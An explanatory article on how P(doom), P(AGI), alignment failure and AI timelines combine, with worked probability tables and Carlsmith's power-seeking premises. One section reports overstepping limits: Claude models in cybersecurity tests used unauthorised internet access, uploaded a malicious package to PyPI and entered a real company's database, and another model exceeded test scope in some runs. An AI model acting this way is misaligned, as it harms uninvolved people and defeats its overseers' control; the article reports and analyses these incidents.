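# How P(doom), P(AGI), the probability of alignment failure and AI timelines relate

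## What each of the four quantities measures

Debates about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often involve four estimates. P(doom) is a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as losing control to AI. P(AGI) is the probability that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive work. The probability of alignment failure is the chance that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. AI timelines are forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

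All four quantities are degrees of belief. Nobody can estimate the chance of AI-caused extinction by counting past cases, as an insurer does with car crashes. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that no standard method exists for calculating P(doom), so each person's figure depends on their own view of how fast AI will develop, how hard alignment is and how well institutions will cope. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls the number "a hunch with a percent sign". This affects how much weight the numbers deserve, but much of the confusion about them comes from people comparing estimates of different things.

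### The notation

P(X) is the probability of X, and a vertical bar means "supposing that". So P(doom | AGI) is the probability of catastrophe supposing that AGI arrives. By definition it equals P(doom and AGI) divided by P(AGI).

If AGI arrives in 80 of 100 equally likely futures, and catastrophe follows in 8 of those 80 and in none of the other 20, then P(doom) is 8% and P(doom | AGI) is 8 out of 80, or 10%. If AGI instead arrives in only 20 of the futures and catastrophe still follows in 8, P(doom) is still 8%, but P(doom | AGI) is 40%. Someone who quotes a P(doom) of 8% could hold either view, and the two views differ a lot on how dangerous AGI would be.

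### Timelines and P(AGI)

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AGI arrives. It contains the same information as the values of P(AGI by year T) for every T. The chance that AGI arrives between 2040 and 2050 is the chance of AGI by 2050 minus the chance by 2040, and P(AGI by year T) is the total probability on dates up to T. Someone with "short timelines", who puts most of the probability on the next five years, therefore can't consistently have a low P(AGI by 2035).

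P(AGI) with no date attached is the chance that AGI ever arrives. Two people can both put it at 95% while one expects AGI in 2029 and the other in 2150.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% probability to AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI does arrive by then, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

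Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, which is given an 80% probability. The unconditional P(AGI by T) is therefore the probability attached to each date multiplied by 0.8.

| Year | Chance by then, supposing AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The panel's figures imply a 20% chance that AGI arrives by 2039, 20% that it arrives between then and 2050, 20% between 2050 and 2065, and 20% between 2065 and 2100. The remaining 20% covers both "after 2100" and "never", which the survey question doesn't separate. The overall probability is therefore only 40% by 2050. It passes 50% between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057 if it rises in a straight line. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance by 2100 but a median year of 2047, so their overall probability reaches 40% three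 years earlier.

The multiplication is rough because the 80% and the 2050 are both medians, and the panelist with the median answer to one question may not be the one with the median answer to the other. For example, three panelists might give AGI a 90%, 80% and 30% chance of coming this century and, if it does, a 20%, 50% and 90% chance of coming by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's own two answers gives an 18%, 40% and 27% chance of AGI by 2050, and the median of those is 27%.

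The question asked panelists when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. This makes the question possible to resolve, but the answers may differ from the dates when panelists expect AGI itself. Someone who expects AGI in 2045, and expects colleagues to argue about it for five years, should answer 2050. The Institute had previously corrected its description of a similar forecast. In a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel, a reader objected that the first report gave forecasts of what panelists would say as if they were plain probabilities. The corrected text says that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say that AI in 2030 best matched a scenario of "rapid" progress, which is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress.

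Forecasts of AGI also depend on how it is defined. For this panel, AGI is a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. In a footnote to the same post, the Institute instead defines it as beating top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. Differences like this can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers. The median date in that survey was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labor. Even when the definition stayed the same, the framing of the question moved answers by ten to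 fifteen years.

### Alignment failure

The probability of alignment failure means little without a stated condition. Grey and Segerie count misalignment as one of three causes of AI risk, alongside misuse, where people deliberately do harm with AI, and systemic risk, where harm comes from AI's spread through society without any one system going wrong. They note that current systems already show early examples of misalignment, such as specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats its purpose. The chance that some AI system is misaligned is therefore already close to 100%, which makes it of little use for estimating P(doom).

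The alignment failures that matter for P(doom) are those in systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, written as P(alignment failure | AGI). This probability differs from P(doom | AGI) because a misaligned system might do only limited damage, and a perfectly obedient one might serve someone who wants to do great damage.

### The meanings of P(doom)

The term P(doom) began as shorthand among the rationalists, an online community interested in reasoning and AI risk. It was probably first used in a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, the community's main forum. It reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of AI's dangers.

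The word "doom" still has no fixed meaning. *Disambiguating Doom*, an early attempt to clarify the term, includes among its possible meanings the death of billions, human extinction, and the loss of much of the future's potential moral value. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, found that usage still varied, with some people meaning literal extinction and others including the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. One person's estimate can change greatly with the definition. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave about 20% for an AI takeover, but about 50% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI.

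*Taboo P(doom)* argues for separating extinction from disempowerment because they plausibly call for different measures and our starting estimates for them should be quite different. A commenter there blames the philosopher Nick Bostrom's notion of existential catastrophe for conflating the two. Careful writers also conflate them. For example, Grey and Segerie report that AI researchers in a 2023 survey put "extinction risk" within 100 years at 14.4% on average, but the survey question covered extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment.

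Forecasting panels often use a threshold that is easier to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the event is a catastrophe caused by AI that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. This only partly overlaps with existential catastrophe, because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people and could also permanently lose control to AI without mass death.

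The same survey shows how much the probability of a single outcome depends on the deadline and the condition. If AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, the median expert put the risk at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If progress is slow, the median was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. Extending the deadline can never lower a person's probability of a given catastrophe, but adding a condition can raise or lower it.

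*Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists several things people might mean by the term: AI killing everyone within 5 to 10 years; AI killing everyone within 80 to 200 years; everyone dying shortly after AGI arrives, given that it arrives; and the same for superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability. King adds that there are about ten more, and that the probabilities could differ wildly. One reader gave the plausible example of someone who thinks present language models will never become AGI but real AGI will be hard to align, and who therefore has a high P(doom before 2100) but a low P(doom before 2030).

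Less obviously, P(doom) also depends on what a forecaster assumes people will do about the danger. Some forecasters allow for the laws and safety research they expect, while others assume the world will carry on as it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned of AI extinction for decades, complains in a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* that a useful estimate has to be conditional on actions. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction. A commenter on the post replied that it isn't clear whether such a policy should bring the probability of extinction down to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Answering Yudkowsky's question therefore still requires choosing a target P(doom).

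### "Within the next decade"

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes both posts.

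Hubinger's statement of P(doom) is a good one. It specifies an outcome, the death of all humans, and a deadline, around September 2036, without assuming that AGI arrives. In the notation, it is a risk by a date.

News reports varied in how accurately they repeated the estimate in Hubinger's post. McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* both kept the number, the outcome and the deadline together in the headline. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) gives the deadline as "within the next decade" in the article but "within the decade" beneath the headline, which a reader could easily take to mean by 2030. Maxwell rounded "more than 10%" to "10%" and, in the opening sentence, changed the deadline to "in the future" and added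 the condition "without proper safeguards", which was not in the post. A week later, Shendruk quoted the post correctly but a few lines down wrote of "the greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030".

The slip probably happened because "decade" can mean either the next ten years or the 2020s, and because Coxon wrote "end of the decade". The difference matters because if a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years, only about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030, and fewer for anyone who expects the dangerous systems to come late in the period.

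People can just as easily drop an estimate's conditions when they add it to a list. A list may show Hubinger's figure beside 50% for Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. Irving's estimate is conditional on someone creating superintelligence, and without that condition he looks far more pessimistic than Hubinger. If both men mean extinction, and superintelligence had a one-in-four chance of arriving and doing its damage within the decade, Irving's 50% would come to 12.5% and the two would agree.

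### Two numbers in place of one

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed replacing P(doom) with two numbers, P(AGI) and P(doom | AGI). The split is appealing because estimating each number takes different knowledge. P(AGI) depends on factors such as computing power, investment and the limits of current methods, while P(doom | AGI) depends on how hard alignment is and what institutions would do. Giving both numbers would also show which of the two worlds sketched earlier a person has in mind when they say "8%".

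Another commenter doubted that splitting P(doom) in two makes the estimate more reliable. Doom is a one-off event with no base rate, and betting doesn't provide its usual check on estimates, because people who think the risk is underrated don't expect to be alive to collect their winnings. The commenter would be more persuaded by an explanation of how a given development raises or lowers the danger. This is a fair complaint about where the numbers come from, and the split doesn't address it.

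The split can show where people disagree. *In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that even the single number helps people who know the term see slightly faster where everyone stands and where they differ. A pair of numbers does this better. If two people agree on P(doom | AGI) but differ on P(doom), they most likely disagree about whether and when AGI is coming, and they can stop arguing about alignment.

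The pair still lacks dates and leaves out catastrophes from AI that falls short of AGI. The table below lists the quantities with dates added. The phrases in its last column are synonyms only if the speakers also mean the same thing by "AGI" and "doom".

| Quantity | What it assumes | Deadline | True synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(AGI by T) | Nothing beyond a definition of AGI | Year T | "Chance of AGI before the end of year T" |
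| AI timeline | Nothing beyond a definition of AGI | Every date at once | "P(AGI by T) for all T"; "distribution over AGI arrival dates" |
| P(AGI) | Nothing beyond a definition of AGI | None | "Chance that AGI ever arrives" |
| P(alignment failure \| AGI) | AGI arrives | None unless stated | "Chance that AGI is misaligned" |
| Risk by a date: P(doom by T) | Nothing about AGI | Year T | "Unconditional P(doom) by T" |
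| Risk given AGI: P(doom \| AGI) | AGI arrives at some point | None unless stated, though some speakers mean "soon after AGI" | "P(doom) conditional on AGI" |
| Risk given AGI at a date: P(doom \| AGI in period D) | AGI arrives in period D | None unless stated; D dates AGI's arrival and not the catastrophe | "P(doom) if AGI comes in period D" |

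## How the quantities combine into one estimate

The simplest way to estimate P(doom) is to multiply P(AGI) by the probability of doom if AGI is built. In 80,000 Hours' *#72*, a 2020 podcast interview, the philosopher Toby Ord gave about a 50% chance that someone builds AI more intelligent than humanity within a century. If that happens, he gave humanity an 80% chance of keeping control of its future through the transition. The risk given AGI is therefore 20%, and multiplying it by 50% gives a risk of about 10% this century.

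The full formula can show whether AGI in 2030 would be more dangerous than AGI in 2100, which a single multiplication can't. It also accounts for catastrophes caused by AI less capable than AGI.

### The summing formula

Pick a deadline, T, and divide the time before it into periods. Either AGI first arrives in one of those periods or it hasn't arrived by T. Exactly one of these cases will come true, so every future in which AI causes a catastrophe by T belongs to exactly one of them. To get P(doom by T), take the probability of each case, multiply it by the risk supposing that case, and add up the results. Statisticians call this the law of total probability. With Σ meaning "add up over all the periods before T", it reads:

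P(doom by T) = Σ P(AGI arrives in period i) × P(doom by T | AGI arrives in period i), plus P(no AGI by T) × P(doom by T | no AGI by T)

The answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implied a 20% chance that AGI arrives by 2039 and a 20% chance that it arrives between then and 2050, which leaves a 60% chance of no AGI by 2050. If AGI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe in either period, and any catastrophe follows soon after arrival, each period contributes 20% of 20%, or 4 percentage points. AGI therefore adds 8 points to the risk of catastrophe by 2050.

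The Forecasting Research Institute's risk survey gives a rough guide to the risk from AI short of AGI. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. Some of that 1% presumably comes from AGI that arrives in the 2030s or 2040s, so it probably overstates the risk from lesser AI alone. Even so, it adds only 0.6 points (60% of 1%), for a total of 8.6%. This risk makes up a larger share of the total for people who doubt that AGI is near. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at 5% would get 1 point of risk from AGI and 0.95 points from AI short of AGI.

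### Which terms are necessary

To use the formula, a forecaster needs a timeline, a risk given AGI for each period, and a risk from AI short of AGI. The timeline already gives P(AGI by T), and together with the risks given AGI it gives the undated P(doom | AGI), so neither is a separate input. P(doom | AGI) is the average of the risks given AGI for each period, weighted by how likely AGI is to arrive in each. It can change when the forecaster's timeline changes, even if they think AGI in any given year is as dangerous as before.

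The probability of alignment failure is part of the risk of doom given AGI. A forecaster can estimate that risk directly or multiply a series of conditional probabilities, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith does. A direct estimate already allows for the chance that alignment succeeds, so multiplying it by the probability of alignment failure would count that chance twice.

People rarely publish all the terms behind their estimates. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%. His inputs included a 50% chance that AI reaches human level within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity at scale. If the second figure assumes that AI has reached human level, their product is more than 25%, so he must also have allowed for something that lowers the risk, such as attacks that fail.

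The deadline affects the risks as well as the timeline, because AGI that arrives a year before T has only a year to cause a catastrophe that counts towards the estimate. In the darker of the two endings of AI 2027, a scenario that the forecaster Eli Lifland co-wrote in 2025, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 but doesn't kill almost everyone until 2030. Lifland explained in *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the AIs in the story are in no rush and first make sure that they could survive on their own. Someone certain of that story would put P(doom by the end of 2028) at zero, even though superintelligence would have existed for a year by then.

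A model that TD_Pilditch posted on the Effective Altruism Forum quantifies the lag. If someone builds AGI by 2070, the model gives a 5.3% chance (±3.4 points) of existential catastrophe from loss of control by 2070 and an 11.2% chance (±6.9 points) by 2100. The margins of error are wide, but over half of the risk by 2100 comes after 2070. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* observed that such distinctions matter little in scenarios with a fast takeoff, where AI very quickly goes from roughly human level to far beyond it and gains a decisive advantage. In those scenarios, nearly all the risk falls within a few years of AGI.

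### Why a shorter timeline raises P(doom)

A forecaster who adopts a shorter timeline might raise their P(doom) by a given date because AGI is more likely to arrive by then, or because they believe that early AGI is more dangerous. People often confuse these two reasons.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance of catastrophe given AGI, and assumes that any catastrophe would follow soon after AGI arrives. The risk of catastrophe by 2050 is then 40% × 20%, or 8%. If the forecaster raises the chance of AGI by 2050 to 80%, the risk by 2050 doubles to 16%, even though the risk given AGI is still 20%.

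This effect depends on the estimate having a deadline. If the same forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive eventually, the risk with no deadline is 20% on either timeline. The shorter timeline brings the danger forward, which matters a lot to people alive today, but it doesn't change humanity's overall odds.

AGI might be more dangerous if it arrives early, for example because safety researchers would have had less time to prepare. Someone who believes this assigns a higher risk to early AGI, which can raise their P(doom) even if their timeline stays the same. The table shows what happens if the risk from AGI that arrives by 2050 is 30% instead of 20%.

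| Chance of AGI by 2050 | Risk if AGI arrives by 2050 | Risk by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 16% |
| 40% | 30% | 12% |
| 80% | 30% | 24% |

Someone who changes their mind on both points triples their estimate of the risk by 2050, from 8% to 24%. The shorter timeline alone would add 8 of those 16 points and the greater danger alone would add 4, while the other 4 appear only when both change.

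Asking a forecaster for the risk given AGI in an early period and in a late one shows whether they think the danger of AGI depends on when it arrives. The question should allow the same number of years after arrival in both cases, because a fixed deadline gives early AGI longer to do damage. Suppose that half of the risk from AGI arriving between 2039 and 2050 falls after 2050. The panel's timeline then gives 4 percentage points of risk by 2050 from AGI before 2039 and 2 from AGI between 2039 and 2050, or 6% in total. If the chance of AGI before 2039 rises from 20% to 60%, the chance of AGI by 2050 doubles, but the risk by 2050 more than doubles, to 14%. The risk grows faster only because more of it falls before the deadline, since the example assumes that AGI is equally dangerous in both periods.

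### Lifland's 2022 forecast

Lifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for their risk given AGI in each of five periods. He knew of no earlier survey that had asked how risk varies with timelines. His own answer includes every number needed for the sum. It illustrates the method but is not a current estimate, because it dates from September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

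The table multiplies his risk for each period by his probability that AGI arrives in that period. The last two columns keep his risks but use a much shorter, made-up timeline.

| AGI arrives | Risk if it arrives then | Probability, 2022 | Contribution | Probability, shorter timeline | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65% | 0% | 0% |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.8% | 40% | 24% |
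| 2030–2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.4% | 40% | 22% |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 10% | 5% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.1% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Total | | 100% | 50.45% | 100% | 55.5% |

The 2022 total of 50.45% fits the overall risk of about 50% that Lifland started from. This shows his numbers are consistent, but it isn't independent evidence for them, because he chose the risks for each period to express the same intuitions. The forecast has no deadline and no separate term for AI short of AGI. "After 2060" also includes any chance that AGI never comes.

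The 2022 timeline gives a 50% chance of AGI by about 2050. This matches AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which gives Lifland's median as roughly 2050 in July 2022 and 2035 in January 2026. The made-up timeline has an even earlier median, in the early 2030s. It brings AGI forward by almost two decades compared with the 2022 timeline, but adds only five percentage points to the overall risk.

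Changing the timeline could not raise the total much further. The total is a weighted average of the five risks, so it can't fall outside their range. If Lifland had been certain of AGI before 2025, his P(doom) would have been 65%, and if he had been certain of AGI after 2060, it would have been 45%. Since AGI did not arrive before 2025, the maximum is now 60%. A forecaster who started with these numbers could reach 80% only by deciding that AGI is more dangerous than they had thought.

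The risk by a particular date changes much more. If catastrophe follows soon after arrival, Lifland's risk by 2040 is the sum of the first three contributions, or about 21% on the 2022 timeline and 46% on the shorter one. Most of that 25-point rise comes from the higher probability of arrival by 2040. If every period had carried the same 50.45% risk, the figure would still have risen by about 22 points, from 19% to 40%.

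Lifland's risk estimates fall by only five points from each period to the next, which he explains by dividing up the 50% of futures that go well. In 10% of all futures, alignment is not very hard and common-sense precautions are enough, so the date hardly matters. In another 20%, researchers solve alignment mainly through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AIs. Extra years help there, but Lifland was unsure how much, because researchers might not have powerful systems to study during those years.

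The remaining 20% are futures in which governance and coordination also slow AI down. Lifland wasn't sure a later date would help with this at all, since the developers in the lead by then might not care about alignment. He leaned slightly towards thinking it would, because longer timelines probably come with more warning shots, which are smaller incidents that alert people to the danger.

The timeline matters far more when risk falls more steeply across the periods. Hjalmar Wijk, who answered the same questions in Lifland's thread, gave risks of 92%, 88%, 70%, 45% and 25% for the five periods. Weighting these by Lifland's 2022 timeline gives 48%, slightly below Lifland's own total, while weighting them by the shorter timeline gives 70%. So two people who agree on when AGI is coming, and almost agree on P(doom), can still revise their P(doom) by very different amounts after the same news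 about timelines.

### Common errors

Ord's 10% risk this century already includes the 50% chance that AGI doesn't arrive by then. Mistaking it for a risk given AGI and multiplying it by 50% gives 5%, which counts that chance twice. Reporting his 20% risk given AGI as the risk this century is the opposite mistake, because it treats AGI as certain. *Stop talking about p(doom)* points out that people use the same term for both kinds of number, which makes both mistakes easy. One way to tell them apart is that a risk by a date would roughly halve if AGI by that date became half as likely, while a risk given AGI would not change.

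Comparing estimates with different deadlines can also mislead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's risk survey, the median expert put the risk by 2100 five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. But the median estimate was 1% by 2030 for rapid progress and 2% by 2100 for slow progress, so comparing those two figures would make slow progress look twice as dangerous.

The probabilities being multiplied can also have different deadlines. With a 60% chance of AGI by 2070, TD_Pilditch's 5.3% gives a 3.2% risk by 2070. Multiplying the same 60% by the 11.2% figure gives 6.7%, which is the risk by 2100 only from AGI that arrives by 2070. An estimate of the total risk by 2100 requires a separate term for AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100.

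Another common error is to read a median date as a prediction. The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, and most of the probability can lie years to either side of it. *Broad timelines* (Ord 2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, who forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely single year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI arrives by then. His median is 2030, and he leaves a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. Ord argues that almost everyone who hears "four years" will understand something like three to five years, and that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

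Ord also divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential terms, which makes the error's effect on P(doom) easy to see. The table assumes an illustrative 20% risk of catastrophe given AGI, and that any catastrophe follows AGI quickly.

| By January of | Chance of AGI | Risk using the whole distribution | Risk treating 2030 as certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 28% | 5.6% | 0% |
| 2033 | 63% | 12.6% | 20% |
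| 2037 | 76% | 15.2% | 20% |

Treating the median as a prediction of the year AGI arrives means assigning no risk to earlier years and too much to the years just after it. A forecaster who did this would see no reason to prepare for AGI before 2029, although Kokotajlo's distribution gives a more than one-in-four chance that AGI arrives before then.

News outlets have also confused the most likely year with the median. The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, complained that several outlets had compared its old most likely year, 2027, with newer medians. By its own record, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, so starting from 2027 instead of 2028 exaggerates the change. Some of the articles also implied that the group had been confident of 2027, which it never was.

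A median may also be conditional, as the expert panel's median of 2050 is. If the risk given AGI is 20%, ignoring that condition would raise the estimated risk by 2050 from 8% to 10%.

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project's more recent forecasts use a different condition. They assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government intervention to slow it down. Suppose that such a forecast gives a 60% chance of AGI by some year, and that there is a one-in-four chance of a slowdown long enough to push AGI past that year. The unconditional P(AGI) by then is 45%. If the risk given AGI is 20%, the overall risk is 9%, rather than the 12% obtained by using the 60% forecast directly. The estimate of risk given AGI also has to match the forecast's condition. A forecaster who uses this timeline but estimates a low risk given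 AGI because they expect governments to slow AI down is contradicting the timeline's assumption.

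## Alignment failure as a step between AGI and catastrophe

Because a misaligned AGI need not cause a catastrophe and an obedient one still could, the probability of alignment failure is only one input to P(doom). The risk given AGI is the sum of two parts, each of which supposes that AGI exists:

P(doom | AGI) = P(failure) × P(doom | failure) + P(no failure) × P(doom | no failure)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AGI is misaligned, a 30% chance of catastrophe if it is, and a 5% chance if it isn't. Misaligned AGI then contributes 12 percentage points of risk (40% × 30%) and aligned AGI contributes 3 (60% × 5%), so the total risk of catastrophe given AGI is 15%. Reading the 40% as P(doom) would overstate this forecaster's estimate almost threefold.

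P(doom | AGI) can also be higher than the probability of alignment failure. Someone who thinks alignment is easy but distrusts the people who will control AGI might give alignment a 5% chance of failing, and catastrophe a 50% chance if alignment fails and a 10% chance if it succeeds. Their P(doom | AGI) is then 12%.

### Misalignment without catastrophe

In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

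In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. By September, after a longer investigation, it had concluded that the behavior was misaligned. The two faults it identified were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

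In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Researchers then re-ran the model from points partway through the incident, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

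Still, none of the models pursued a goal beyond its exercise, worked with other AI agents or tried to hide what it had done. The harm was real but tiny compared with an existential catastrophe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate case, in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations.

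### Catastrophe without misalignment

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use Claude for purposes such as cyberattacks, surveillance and biological misuse. The malicious aims came from people, and a more capable system that did whatever it was told would have helped them more.

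In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne name misaligned AI and misuse by a terrorist group as the two most salient ways that powerful AI could end humanity. A political or business leader with sole control of an obedient AGI might also cause an existential catastrophe by using it to seize power permanently.

Some misuse is hard to distinguish from alignment failure. If a developer trains a model to refuse to help with weapons and a terrorist tricks it into helping, the model pursues an aim its developer did not intend, but the aim is the terrorist's. A forecaster can classify this case as either alignment failure or misuse, as long as they count it only once in the sum. An AI that obeys a genocidal developer is clearly aligned in the sense of doing what its developer intends, but Cappelen and colleagues would call it misaligned, because they define alignment as having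 goals that keep an AI from destroying humanity.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's (2021) Open Philanthropy report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits the route to catastrophe into six premises and gives a probability for each. It covers only catastrophes in which misaligned AI systems take power from humanity by 2070, not those in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

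These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people. They don't have to be AGI, since they could be poor at much ordinary work.

Each probability in the table is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The last column gives the final result if that row's premise were certain and the other five probabilities stayed the same.

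| Premise (by 2070) | Type | Probability | Running product | Result if certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | Timeline | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | Incentive | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | Alignment failure | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
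| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | Alignment failure | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | Path from failure to catastrophe | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | Path from failure to catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) groups the premises similarly, under timelines, misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences. The boundaries are not exact, because premise 3 is only about how hard alignment is. Premise 4 is the first to include an actual failure, and it also requires enormous damage.

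If the systems are feasible, Carlsmith's estimates imply a 20.8% chance of an alignment failure on the scale of premise 4 (80% × 40% × 65%). Such a failure has a 38% chance of leading to existential catastrophe (40% × 95%), so the risk of catastrophe, still assuming feasibility, is 7.9%. On these estimates, a failure on that scale is more than two and a half times as likely as a catastrophe.

Someone who is certain that the systems will be feasible by 2070 but otherwise agrees with Carlsmith would put the risk at 7.9%, up from his 5.1%. Being certain of either premise 3 or premise 5 instead would raise it to 12.8%. Anyone with a much higher estimate than Carlsmith's must therefore disagree with him about more than timelines. The calculation assumes that the other five probabilities stay the same, which they might not if the systems arrived very soon.

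In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A shorter timeline probably can't explain the whole increase. He had originally suggested adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit all six premises, but even 7.9% plus two points is only 9.9%.

### Reasons for the two lowest probabilities

Carlsmith expected a fully aligned system to be very hard to build, but he gave premise 3 only a 40% probability because he was less sure that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that people would still want to deploy. One reason was that he expected ordinary testing to reveal many alignment problems in advance, unless systems deceived their testers.

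The 2026 incidents weaken that argument. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had shown no sign of misalignment this severe. The misbehavior occurred during its own tests, but it found three of the four incidents only through a later scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts. However, the tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released models, and the company found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behavior. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence against relying on pre-release tests than against being able to catch dangerous systems at all.

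On premise 5, Carlsmith thought there was a very big difference between $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the disempowerment of humanity. He thought people might respond in time to prevent disempowerment, especially if AI improves gradually, but also that a world that had allowed AI to do $1 trillion of damage would be in a dire position.

The trillion-dollar threshold doesn't suit every scenario. A system that gained influence through persuasion and legal purchases might cause little visible damage until it was too late to remove it. Carlsmith accepted that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, so multiplying their probabilities gives a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

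He also warned against putting much weight on the result. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about.

### Uncertainty about the probabilities

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers for their probabilities for Carlsmith's premises, and their answers varied enormously. A later model, built in a program called Analytica, replaced each of Carlsmith's single numbers with a range. Users could make the ranges as wide as the spread of the researchers' answers. They could also give weight to broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of disaster.

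As the ranges widen, the median probability of catastrophe falls from 5% to about 0.75%, but the average stays almost the same. The average is the right number to use for P(doom), so the lower median doesn't mean that knowing less about AI makes the world safer.

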